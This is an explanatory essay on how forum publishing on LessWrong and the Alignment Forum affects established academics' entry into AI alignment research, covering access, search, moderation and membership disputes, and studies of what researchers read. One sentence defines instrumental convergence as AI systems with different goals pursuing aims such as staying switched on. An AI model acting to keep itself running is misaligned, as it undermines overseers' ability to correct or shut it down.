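# Does open, informal publishing make AI alignment easier or harder for established academics to enter?

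## Where alignment research is published and what entering the field costs

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act according to human intentions and values. Much of the work concerns future systems so capable that people could not easily check or correct what they do.

Alignment researchers, like those in most sciences, publish papers in journals and at conferences after other experts have assessed them, a process called peer review. But many also post their ideas first, and sometimes only, on public forums and blogs, where anyone can read them for free and reply, and where no expert has reviewed them beforehand. People in the field disagree about whether this open, informal publishing makes alignment easier or harder to enter for established academics, meaning researchers who already have a publication record and usually a university post in some discipline.

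### The venues

Much alignment writing appears on LessWrong, a public forum that Transformer's December 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* calls "a de facto gathering place for many alignment researchers". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started the site in 2009. Its official subject is human rationality, or how to reason better, and AI became a topic because Yudkowsky and many early members expected it to matter enormously. Alignment research therefore appears alongside posts on transhumanism, decision-making and LessWrong itself.

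The Alignment Forum is narrower and more selective. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, a site from about 2015 for one theoretical branch of the field, the study of what it means for a system to have goals and reason about the world it is part of. According to EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the LessWrong team announced a test version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site on 29 October. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, named as a core goal making it easier for new people to start technical alignment research. By the forum's third birthday several hundred researchers had written about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments there, by the team's count in its 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*

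Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but only its members, 50 to 100 people in 2021, can post without review. Everyone else can submit a post and wait, perhaps a few days, for a decision, or post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. Working on alignment for a living does not guarantee membership. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where non-members can comment.

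Companies and institutes publish on their own websites as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment Science Blog, where some posts have the numbered sections, figures and references of an academic paper. Researchers also use arXiv, the main server for preprints, which are papers made public before or without peer review. Its moderators screen submissions but do not check whether the results are correct.

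Peer review in machine learning happens mostly at conferences, which matter as much as journals do in other sciences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a survey of 69,290 conference papers, treats the big machine learning and language-processing conferences as the places where most peer-reviewed technical safety work appears. One of them, run by the AI researchers' association AAAI, had a special track for alignment in 2026. Researchers in philosophy, mathematics or economics can also publish in their own disciplines' journals. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a 2003 philosophy paper to popularise the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. But these journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature, according to the planners of a new alignment journal in *An alignment journal features and policies* (2026).

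Alignment research is not collected in any one place. When Arb Research, a research consultancy, compiled its third annual review of technical AI safety in 2025, its team went through every arXiv paper on alignment, every Alignment Forum post and a year of Twitter. The team's *Methodology* page also lists LessWrong's AI posts, conference pages and several bloggers' lists of links as sources. The team narrowed some 3,300 candidate links to a list of about 800.

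### What a visitor to the forums sees

A post looks like a blog article, with a title, an author's name (often a pseudonym), a date and a number. It can be as short as a paragraph or as long as a paper, and it can include equations. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb is that a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab is worth posting. Much of the text consists of links to earlier posts that introduced the terms and arguments it relies on.

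The comment thread appears below the post, with each reply indented under the comment it answers. This keeps an objection, the author's response and a third person's correction together. The author usually takes part. The thread can be more useful than the post itself, and authors sometimes concede there that the post was wrong but leave its text unchanged.

The number beside each post and comment is its karma, the score it gets from readers' votes. LessWrong tells new users to vote up whatever they want to see more of, so the score measures both interest and approval. Comments also have a separate vote for agreement, so readers can vote up a good argument even if they reject its conclusion. According to jimrandomh, an ordinary vote from a new account counts for one point, while a "strong" vote counts for six points from a user with 1,000 karma and sixteen from a user with 500,000. A score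 of 60 could come from sixty ordinary votes by new users or ten strong votes by users with 1,000 karma.

A sequence is a series of posts in a fixed order. In its 2021 FAQ, the Alignment Forum recommended four sequences as introductions to the field, including *Embedded Agency* by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI and *Value Learning* by Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The capitalised name "the Sequences" refers to a separate set of about 700 posts on rationality that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. LessWrong strongly encourages newcomers to read these, or at least a selection of fifty, and compares the knowledge its members expect of them to the calculus that people at a mathematics conference take for granted.

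LessWrong moderators review every new user's first post and first comment before it goes live, and they hold new users who write about AI to a particularly high standard. New accounts are limited to three comments a day and one post a week. Established academics start with zero karma, like everyone else, and LessWrong relaxes the comment limit as they gain more.

Forum moderators decide whether a newcomer's contribution suits the site, and readers assess it after it is posted, so it is not peer-reviewed in the academic sense. Nobody has vouched for the result in a preprint either, but a preprint has the form of a paper, with an abstract, a survey of related work and references, and arXiv keeps the earlier versions when the author uploads a new one. A peer-reviewed paper has also passed review by two or more experts whom an editor or a conference committee chose. If it appears in a journal,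 it becomes what publishers call the version of record, which *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026) defines as the definitive, unchanging form of the work. The same idea can appear as a post in March, a preprint in June and a conference paper the following year, though many ideas never get beyond a post.

### Why the forums came to matter

For a long time, academics had little interest in alignment. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Exceptions included Bostrom at Oxford and Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016. But in 2010, an author with an argument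 about superintelligent machines could send it to few journals, while many people on a forum wanted to read it.

Speed was another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Some researchers expect AI to match human abilities within a few years and are reluctant to spend the hours that a formal paper takes. The LessWrong team wrote in the Alignment Forum's FAQ that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to bring researchers together, but that a well-designed forum with immediate publication and ratings by many readers was now better.

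Many authors also worked outside universities, at companies, at non-profits funded by donations, or on their own. They didn't need an affiliation to post, and no promotion committee was counting their papers.

In a 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger divided the field into three communities: academia, the industry laboratories that build large models, and everyone else. Krueger described LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the effective altruism movement as big parts of the third community. Krueger was unsure where to put newer organisations such as Redwood Research, a non-profit, and tentatively placed them in the third as well. The division matters because complaints about forum writing are mostly about that community.

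These communities are connected, though. *What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by two doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. It found that university and company authors form distinct clusters, but more than 95% of all authors belong to one connected network. A small group who have worked at more than one institution link much of that network. The students chose the papers by hand, and their map leaves out anyone who only writes posts, so it is better evidence about Krueger's first two communities than about the third.

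Academics also disregard AI safety less than they used to. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came from outside the older safety community. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the team could check, only 150 had a visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder. Many researchers therefore now publish on AI safety without such a tie, and perhaps without reading LessWrong.

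How far an academic can rely on conferences to enter the field depends on the topic. The same count found 657 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but 27 on agent foundations and nine on control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned. The count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, which its compilers call a large part of safety work. A machine learning professor interested in interpretability can probably enter through conferences, but a logician or decision theorist interested in agent foundations will find the forums much harder to avoid.

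### What it costs to enter

Entry cost is the time and effort a researcher must spend, and the career risk they must take, before they can contribute to a new field. It is easier to think about in steps because the forums affect some steps differently from others.

| Step | What the newcomer has to do |
|---|---|
| Getting access | Learn that the work exists, open it, and reach the author with a question or objection |
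| Reading | Follow the vocabulary, the assumptions and the argument |
| Judging | Decide whether the work is right, and whether it is new |
| Citing | Refer to it in a way that editors, reviewers and later readers accept |
| Publishing | Put out work that the field will read and an employer will credit |

Publishing without peer review saves the author months and gives readers the work free and early. But reviewers who do their job make the author define terms and explain how the result relates to older work, and they catch some of the errors. Without reviewers, each reader has to work these things out alone. Someone who has followed the forums for years can do this quickly, because they know the terms and which authors tend to be careful. It takes longer for an economist who finds the work through a search engine and knows neither.

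Formal publication puts more of the burden on the author. Writing for a conference takes weeks of work that teach the author nothing about alignment, and the paper may then be rejected for reasons unrelated to its quality. The planners of the new journal say that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that conferences favour short-term gains in what models can do over conceptual understanding. The planners have a journal to promote, but they are equally critical of the forums, where they find that expert scrutiny often goes only to the most popular work. An accepted conference paper does give its author a line on a CV that a hiring committee understands. That may outweigh the lost time for an established academic, but perhaps not for an independent researcher on a one-year grant.

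### The two positions

Some people think the forums make entry harder for academics. Researchers have limited time and decide what to read from signals such as the journal, the author's record and the references. A forum post by a pseudonymous author offers few of these. It may also assume knowledge of dozens of earlier posts, use private terms for ideas that other disciplines named long ago, and never state its claim precisely enough to test. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), the new journal's first announcement, says that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of older institutions but usually lack certified quality and institutional standing. Krueger goes further and argues that not publishing formally also protects authors from competition. On this view, academics stay away because alignment researchers have not done the ordinary work of explaining their field to them, and the remedy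 is to write proper papers.

Those who think the forums make entry easier point to the difficulties that academic publishing creates for people outside the speciality. Many journal articles are behind a paywall. Conference papers are short, dense and written partly to satisfy reviewers. Experts who know what is wrong with a paper say so in confidential reports or private conversations that newcomers never hear. On a forum, the text is free and often plainer in tone, objections appear directly below it, and a stranger can ask the author a question and may get an answer the same day. According to Transformer's article, which otherwise criticises the field's insularity, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum host detailed, good-faith discussions of a kind that traditional venues rarely see. On this view, academics who find the forums strange are just unfamiliar with the custom and will get used to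 it after a few weeks of reading, and other sciences would do well to adopt it.

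## Getting access: who can find, open and answer the work

Advocates of forum publishing usually start by pointing out that anyone can open a LessWrong post, while a reader without a subscription may have to pay for a journal article. How much this matters to established academics depends on their discipline and their university's library. They also have to find the work first, and they may want to answer it afterwards.

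| | Finding it | Opening it | Answering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | Web search, links from other posts, word of mouth | Free | Comment below the post, once a moderator has approved a newcomer's first one |
| Preprint | Google Scholar, arXiv's daily lists | Free | Email the author or write another paper |
| Machine learning conference paper | Google Scholar, library databases, the conference programme | Usually free | Ask at the talk or poster, or email |
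| Journal article | Google Scholar, library databases | Free or paywalled, depending on the journal | Email, or submit a formal comment or a new paper |

### Who meets a paywall

Most machine learning research is already free to read. The big conferences post accepted papers online, and many researchers also put preprints on arXiv. For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction about preprints. Nine called preprinting a norm in their community. Five put all their papers on a preprint server, and only two had never used one. Other disciplines can be less open to preprints. One interviewee's former adviser in biotechnology had not allowed her to post her master's thesis, and another's adviser, who came from chemistry, saw little value in preprints. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common any of this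 is, but they are consistent with what is on arXiv. A machine learning professor therefore gains little from forum posts being free.

Access to journal papers is more mixed. In *Does Open Access Foster Interdisciplinary Citation?*, Nishikawa and Murakami (2024) sorted journal papers from 2017 by whether Web of Science, a large subscription database, listed a free version at the end of 2022. By their counts, about half of the papers in psychology and psychiatry had no free version, compared with 39% in mathematics and 67% in computer science. The computer science figure may not reflect how openly AI researchers publish, because it covers only journals and machine learning researchers mostly publish at conferences.

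Their figures leave out philosophy and economics. Most humanities papers were open by 2020, according to *Evaluating Open Access Advantages for Citations and Altmetrics (2011-21)* (2024). Philosophy may differ from that average. Economists often post free manuscripts of their articles, but they do so much more for articles in the most cited journals. So a reader who meets a paywall in these disciplines can often, but not always, find a free copy elsewhere with some effort.

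Established academics rarely have to work around paywalls, because their library has usually paid for access. Paywalls are a bigger obstacle for an independent alignment researcher who wants to read the psychology or philosophy that academics accuse the forums of ignoring. They therefore affect how easily forum authors can use academic work more than how easily academics can enter alignment.

### What free access changes

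Two randomised trials by Philip Davis, then at Cornell University, provide the best evidence on what happens without a paywall. Earlier studies had mostly compared articles that authors chose to make free with those left behind a paywall. Authors may make their best work free, so a difference in citations between the two groups might have nothing to do with access.

Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, chose at random which articles would be free, rather than leaving the choice to authors. They made 247 articles from 11 physiology journals free as soon as they appeared online, while another 1,372 stayed behind the paywall for the usual first year. Over six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads, 42% more PDF downloads and 23% more unique visitors. They did not get more citations. Nine to twelve months after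 publication, 59% of the free articles had at least one citation, compared with 63% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The second trial ran longer and covered more disciplines than the first, which tracked citations to physiology articles for only a year. In *Open access, readership, citations*, Davis (2011) followed 712 free articles and 2,533 paywalled ones for three years, in 36 journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities. The free articles again had more downloads and a broader audience, but again got no more citations, and got them no sooner. Davis's explanation is that most people who write papers work at research universities with good libraries. The extra readers were probably people who use research but rarely publish any.

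Researchers still dispute whether free access increases citations. *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman, 2021) reviewed 134 studies and found that 64, just under half, confirmed an advantage for free articles. *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage* (Ottaviani, 2016) studied articles that became free when an embargo ended, so authors had not chosen which ones to make free, and found an advantage of up to 19%. *The state of OA* (2018), a large study of how common free articles are, includes two other estimates, 8% and 40%. Davis's first trial had enough articles to detect a difference of about 20%, but it could easily have missed one of 8%.

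The evidence is slightly more favourable to the forums when readers come from another discipline, as academics approaching alignment do. Huang, Neylon and colleagues (2024) found in *Open access research outputs receive more diverse citations* that free work is cited by a wider range of fields, institutions and regions. It was the largest study of its kind, with 19 million research outputs and 420 million citation links, according to The Publication Plan's *Open access publishing broadening the impact of research* (2024). In computer science, Nishikawa and Murakami found that papers in fully free journals were cited more by other fields than paywalled papers were, but less by computer scientists. Neither study was randomised, and free journals differ from paywalled ones in other ways, so free access may not be the cause.

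All of these studies compare journal articles with other journal articles. A free article in a physiology journal still has the journal's name on it, and librarians can catalogue it and search engines can index it. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on forum posts.

### Finding a post

Free access doesn't help academics who never learn that the work exists. In *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform*, Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach (2021) randomly selected half of 3,200 articles from 64 peer-reviewed journals and promoted links to them for six months through TrendMD, which recommends articles across different publishers' sites. After a year, the promoted articles had 50% more citations than the others. The paper lists TrendMD among its author affiliations, so the result needs independent replication. If it holds up, helping researchers come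 across an article raises its citations more than making it free does.

Academics who are new to a topic often begin with Google Scholar. It crawls the web for documents that look like scholarly articles, with a title, named authors, an abstract and a list of references. It works best on sites that label these parts in machine-readable form, as arXiv, the conferences and the publishers do. Forum posts usually lack several of these parts, and most have no proper entry in Google Scholar. Some appear there only as bare citations, because an indexed paper cites them.

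Library databases such as Web of Science are stricter. Its staff choose which journals and conference proceedings to include, so a post can't get in, however good it is. Some peer-reviewed work is missing too, because the database concentrates on each discipline's core journals, as Davis and colleagues point out.

Incomplete search results can mislead a careful researcher more than a paywall would, because a paywall at least shows that an article exists. An economist who searches Google Scholar for work on AI systems that hide their aims will find plenty of preprints and conference papers, and could reasonably assume that they are the whole literature. If the argument began in a series of posts, the economist will learn about those posts only from a paper that cites them.

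General search engines cover the forums, and searching for a distinctive phrase often brings up the right post immediately, but a newcomer has to know the phrase. Chatbots now also send people to LessWrong, though the moderators mention this mainly because it has given them more submissions to screen.

Once academics have found one good post, its links lead to others, and the site sorts posts by topic. Official guides are less reliable. A reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 commented under the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* that they had started with *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the reading list. They found it a confusing introduction and did not realise at first that there was anything important to read beyond the four recommended sequences. Another commenter later complained that the list had nothing on interpretability. The forum's staff agreed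 that the list needed updating and said they had not got round to it.

### Is there a moat?

Krueger, the Montreal professor, suspects that being hard to find has advantages for people already in the field. In the 2023 LessWrong post, Krueger described urging alignment researchers outside academia to write up their work for machine learning conferences. They replied that this would be a lot of work, and that they could just talk to each other, since everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

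Krueger's self-described cynical reading was that researchers who don't publish put a moat around their work. Newcomers have to talk to these researchers, who become gatekeepers and don't have to worry that somebody more skilled will pick apart or surpass their work. When readers objected, Krueger replied that researchers who avoid academic publishing also avoid competition, whether or not they intend to, and that more competition would push them to write more clearly.

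One reader answered that newcomers don't have to talk to anyone, because they can follow a link to the Alignment Forum. This reader thought any barrier was around the academic journals, which often charge for access and favour more cryptic writing. Another reader thought that publishing on the forum put authors at risk rather than protecting them, because academics give credit for papers, so somebody else could publish an idea from a post and get the recognition. This reader also thought the researchers' own explanation was enough, that formatting work for academia takes time they would rather spend on research.

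The reply about links is right about opening a post, but it assumes that the academic has the link. An academic can get it from a friend in the field, but probably not from a library database. The reply also applies only to work on a forum. Some of the researchers Krueger described were relying on conversation, which can't be linked to. In that case, "moat" seems to me a fair description of the effect on outsiders, whatever the motive.

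Conference records only partly support the argument. Most of the safety papers at the big machine learning conferences in 2026 had no visible tie to a known safety organisation or funder, so the forums have not kept academics out of AI safety as a whole. Agent foundations, which relies much more on forum posts, barely appears at those conferences. This could be because the reliance on forums keeps academics out, but it could also be because reviewers lack interest or few people work on it.

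Authors can also seek out academic readers. One alignment researcher who writes about the brain reported that, after two years without a peer-reviewed neuroscience paper, far more neuroscientists knew the researcher's ideas in detail than was typical for such a newcomer. A colleague who writes both papers and posts replied that this took unusual initiative and was in many ways harder than publishing papers.

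### Answering on the Alignment Forum

An academic who sees a mistake in an Alignment Forum post can comment there without review only if they are a member. Otherwise, they can submit a comment for approval, or comment on the LessWrong copy and hope that a member or administrator promotes it. Membership is hard to get because the forum's staff usually offer it only after several existing members are excited about someone's work. In August 2026, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* still gave the number of members as 50 to 100, the same as five years earlier.

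The best-documented complaint about access is *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 post by a doctoral student who worked on interpretability. The student had applied for membership twice in 2020 and heard nothing. A co-author, Owen Shen, was already a member and asked a moderator on the student's behalf. The moderator suggested that the two first post their joint review of interpretability research on LessWrong. They declined, partly because the student had an academic audience and thought most newcomers would see LessWrong as a site about rationality. A third application also got no reply. Shen eventually posted the review, but the student could not answer comments on it. The student then asked again, and a moderator said no.

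The student accepted that a forum needs standards, but objected that nobody outside could tell what they were and that the only way to get an answer was to know a member. The student predicted that other AI researchers would react badly on learning that they could join a safety forum's discussions only by posting on a rationality forum and waiting for someone to notice.

A member of the forum's team apologised and explained that the application form was never meant to produce a reply. Staff used it as background when deciding whom to invite. Members can promote other people's posts, which makes them more like curators or a conference committee than authors. When the team was planning the forum, almost every researcher it consulted said they would not take part in an open one, because open forums attract so much poor writing. The student could not answer comments as a co-author because of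 a bug, which the team promised to fix.

The team member also said the student did not currently meet the bar, and would need further highly relevant papers or excellent references. But the team member admitted they might have a blind spot about interpretability. Researchers could publish that work in ordinary computer science venues, so much of it had happened out of the moderators' view. An established academic with a strong record elsewhere could run into the same problem.

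The two sides disagreed about whether the Alignment Forum was more closed than academia. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it there, than to get a post onto the forum. The team member thought posting on LessWrong and messaging an administrator was much easier than submitting to a journal. They conceded that many computer scientists were already used to conferences, so academic submission was much less of an obstacle for them than it seemed to someone outside academia.

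Another commenter noted that "closed" could refer to who can read the discussion or who can write in it. They thought the forum had made alignment work much easier for the public to read than academic research. After following the argument, they decided it was also easier for the public to contribute to, since anyone could post on LessWrong. But they doubted that academics would see it that way, and they had not seen it that way themselves before reading the complaint.

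Non-members could not submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum until August 2021. The forum's team now promises them a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the work. Meanwhile, the text appears on LessWrong, where people can discuss it. If the team accepts it, the author can answer comments on it directly. This addresses much of the student's complaint, although academics who don't want their name on LessWrong still can't avoid it.

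### Getting past LessWrong's moderators

LessWrong has no membership list, but moderators check a newcomer's first post and comment. LessWrong tells new users that a first post is "a bit like an application" to a university. One reader said this wording would make them delay too long and throw away usable ideas. The moderator Raemon shared the worry, since the people who take such warnings most seriously may be the ones who would have written something good.

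In 2023 Raemon estimated that the moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day from new users, while two or three a day met the standard. Many of the rejected submissions were hopeless. One reader who looked through them found an article in Chinese and a message from someone who heard voices at night. So an academic's chances are presumably much better than these figures suggest.

However, an academic could still be rejected for some of the standard reasons. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists failing to address earlier discussion that the site's readers already know, and missing "some rationality basics". A decision theorist who knows the published literature thoroughly could still fail the first test by not linking to the relevant posts. Forum users have questioned the second. One thought it odd to expect people to read the Sequences before posting about interpretability.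 An administrator replied that the work benefits from a good grasp of probability, causality and the philosophy of science, and that it didn't matter much where people learned them.

Moderators usually explain a rejection, and authors can appeal by message or in a public thread. Rejected posts and comments also go into a public log, so anyone can check the moderators' judgment. This makes the system more accountable than a journal's, but it also means that academics who use their real name are rejected in public, while normally only the editor, the reviewers and the authors know when a journal rejects a paper. The moderators advise newcomers to start with something short, which limits how much work they can lose.

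Rules on AI-written text have also made it harder to post. In 2025 LessWrong told established users to spend at least one minute on every 50 words they wrote with AI help, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. They also had to vouch for everything in the text and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use any AI-written text.

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its guidance for established users. Authors must now put AI output in a labelled block, including any text that a person wrote and a language model substantially revised. The rule doesn't cover light editing, code, or facts and arguments that the author found with a model's help. Software scores each post for signs of AI writing and automatically rejects those above a threshold, even from established users. The moderators argue that readers want to know what the author thinks, and that a model's rewording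 can change a claim without the author noticing.

Some regular users objected. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, dictates rough drafts, has a model turn them into prose, and then edits the result. He feared that he would have to label several popular posts as AI-written and that readers would then skip them. Moderators answered that the posts were fine and that the detector had scored them zero. Newcomers can't count on moderators to reassure them personally. The rule could be awkward for academics who write in English as a second language and have a model rework whole paragraphs, as many journals allow. EA Forum (2026) chose a milder approach in July and began automatically labelling posts by their detector score.

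### Answering a journal article

Anyone can submit a reply to a journal article without membership or karma, and established academics already know how. But the editor may decide that the point is too small to print, and a reply that goes to reviewers can take months to appear. By then the original author may be working on something else. Most disagreements stay private.

Preprints are quicker to answer only because a critic can post another preprint, as arXiv has no comment threads. Conferences are better for conversation because a stranger can argue with an author at their poster, but the stranger has to be able to attend on the day.

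Once an academic's first comment on LessWrong has passed review, they can publicly object to a post and get a public reply from the author the same day. New users can post only a limited number of comments per day, which is enough to point out an error, but a long argument with several people will have to continue the next day.

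## Reading: what academics make of posts, papers and talks

Academics who open a forum post may close it within seconds, and those who read on may face a long argument full of unfamiliar terms. Evidence from 2022 suggests that academics were less willing to spend time on a post than on a paper. It is less clear whether posts are also harder to understand, because academic papers are hard to read too, and getting harder.

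### Whether academics give a post their time

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) summarises between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students. Hobbhahn, who now runs Apollo Research, was doing a PhD at the time. When he sent doctoral students or postdocs a blog post, they tended not to take it seriously. They did take papers seriously, including arXiv preprints that had not been peer reviewed.

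If that is right, these readers were responding to the format of a paper, not to any check on its contents. An author could get their attention by rewriting a post as a preprint, without waiting months for reviewers. The preference wasn't absolute, since one of the three write-ups Hobbhahn listed as especially useful to send people, Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, was a sequence on the Alignment Forum.

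This is thin evidence about established academics, as Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors. He counted short chats, group meetings and invited talks as conversations, and he doesn't report how many people received a post and how many a paper. Some of the conversations took place at a poster inviting questions about AI safety, which presumably attracted people who were already curious.

Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive of AI safety, though they varied a lot. Hobbhahn suggested this was because their status depended on their existing field, they had more experience than he did, and years of working with AI had taught them to distrust hype. When a reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he said he thought it was those who expected AI to transform the world soon, but that his sample was too small to generalise from. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller,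 commenting on the EA Forum copy of *Lessons learned*, found most of the account familiar from his own conversations with 30 to 50 academics.

People took Hobbhahn less seriously when he began with the risk of human extinction, and showed more interest when he began with a technical problem, such as how to understand what happens inside a model. A blog post that opens with extinction might therefore put readers off because of its subject, whatever they think of the format.

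About a year later, Hobbhahn commented on the post that he had since talked to few academics, but to more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society. They were much more receptive, although probably fewer than one in ten changed what they were doing. He didn't discuss posts and papers again in the comment.

Hobbhahn published these findings seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, and they are now dated. AI safety has since become an ordinary topic at the big machine learning conferences, so academics have less reason to dismiss the subject. They may still dismiss blog posts, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since.

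Even a paper that academics take seriously may go unread. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who writes about the brain, sometimes reads a peer-reviewed paper closely and then talks to its author. Some have told him he might be the first person to read their paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and referees. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues in *publish and perish* that academic writing, unlike most writing, does not exist to be read. A forum post with a long comment thread may well have more careful readers than a respectable paper, though perhaps few of them are established academics.

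### What researchers liked once they had agreed to read

The other main study from 2022, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022), looked at what people thought of a text after reading it. Gates and Burns approached randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 were paid to go through eight short introductions to AI safety, and everyone received them in the same order. Participants rated each introduction from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the three ratings into a ranking.

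| Rank | Author | Form | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning professor | Blog series (introduction and first three posts) | 3 |
| 2= | Vael Gates, who co-ran the study | Recorded talk | 7 |
| 2= | Sam Bowman, language-processing professor | Blog post | 1 or 2 |
| 4= | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | Alignment Forum post | 8 |
| 4= | Stuart Russell, AI professor | Short online essay | 1 or 2 |
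| 6 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Recorded talk | 6 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grant-making foundation | Blog post | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at the same foundation | Recorded talk | 4 |

The top two were too close to name a winner with confidence from only 28 people's ratings. On liking, Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly how far off an average from so few people is likely to be. A reader calculated that if researchers in general liked the two equally, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 29% of the time. The exact figure is doubtful because the calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave both.

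The study also can't separate the effect of an item's position from the effect of its content, because the order was fixed. One reader pointed out that a researcher whose first contact with the subject is Carlsmith's talk might react differently, both to that talk and to everything after it.

A blog series did well, but none of the eight items was an academic paper, so we can't tell from the study whether these researchers would have preferred one. Format doesn't explain much of the ranking. The written pieces came first, joint second, joint fourth (twice) and seventh, and the talks came joint second, sixth and last.

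Authorship explains more. Gates and Burns left the authors' names on the pieces. Four of the five favourites came from well-known machine learning researchers, while the two least popular came from people at a foundation. Participants also said they wanted to hear from AI researchers. One reader suggested a follow-up that put famous machine learning names on the unpopular pieces. Gates agreed that status probably mattered, but doubted that the team would have the money, time or access to researchers to test it.

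Gates's talk came joint second, although Gates was not an AI researcher. It was about interviews with roughly a hundred AI researchers, so participants heard what their colleagues thought, along with answers to objections they were likely to have. Gates and Burns concluded that material written for a machine learning audience works best with that audience. They noted that people in the effective altruism movement tended to like the Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith pieces, which did worst in this study.

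The items also made very different claims. Steinhardt argues in the opening posts that AI systems can develop new kinds of behaviour as they grow, and says little there about alignment or extinction. Carlsmith argues directly that AI systems could seek power and cause a catastrophe. Participants complained about philosophical approaches, speculation, an emphasis on fear and a lack of empirical evidence. Several forum readers suspected that Steinhardt won partly by asking the audience to accept less, and pointed out that people can like a text without being persuaded by it.

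So machine learning researchers enjoyed a text that a machine learning professor had written for people like them, even though its format was informal. This is compatible with Hobbhahn's experience, because Gates and Burns's participants had agreed to read whatever they received, while Hobbhahn was sending links to people who could ignore them.

A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings: Russell's essay, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers received Russell's essay best, but their opinions barely changed whichever text they got. Only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have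 missed small effects. None of the readings was a research paper.

### Why research posts can be hard to follow

Introductions for outsiders are the easiest posts to read, but academics who want to contribute have to read research posts, and most of the complaints are about these. The complaints come mainly from individual commenters, many replying to Krueger's 2023 post about academic publishing, so they are better evidence of what bothers people than of how many people it bothers.

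One commenter had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning research. As a graduate student, they had been frustrated by papers that seemed written more to impress a reviewer than to explain the work. But they found research on LessWrong "often" even harder to understand, and had heard the same from colleagues who didn't know the safety literature well.

Length is part of the problem, since forums have no page limit and a single argument may run through a whole sequence of posts. Links to earlier posts spare regular readers the repetition, but a newcomer may have to follow three or four to understand one paragraph.

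Vocabulary is another obstacle. ZY, a commenter on Hobbhahn's post, searched Google for some forum terms and found relevant results only on LessWrong or blogs. ZY also found it confusing that other terms already meant something else in academia.

Many academics in Field's survey were unfamiliar with some of this vocabulary. Seventy percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. The figure was 80% for "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

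The forums account for only part of these numbers. In the same survey, 44% of academics knew as little about Markov random fields, a type of statistical model taught in machine learning courses. And 63% were unfamiliar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult or too numerous for people to check directly, although a 2016 arXiv paper by machine learning researchers had helped to popularise the term. Academics evidently don't always learn a term just because it appears in a paper. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. Those interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, in which case academics in general know even less.

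Academics also complain that posts don't mention related work. ZY had met professors who worked on interpretability and couldn't see why alignment writing on the same subject seemed so unconnected to their papers. Hobbhahn admitted underestimating how much relevant work academia had already done, and said that safety researchers sometimes rediscover what is already known. Another outsider had seen LessWrong users apply the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though the idea were new. A commenter who wanted more discussion of earlier work thought machine learning papers were bad at this too.

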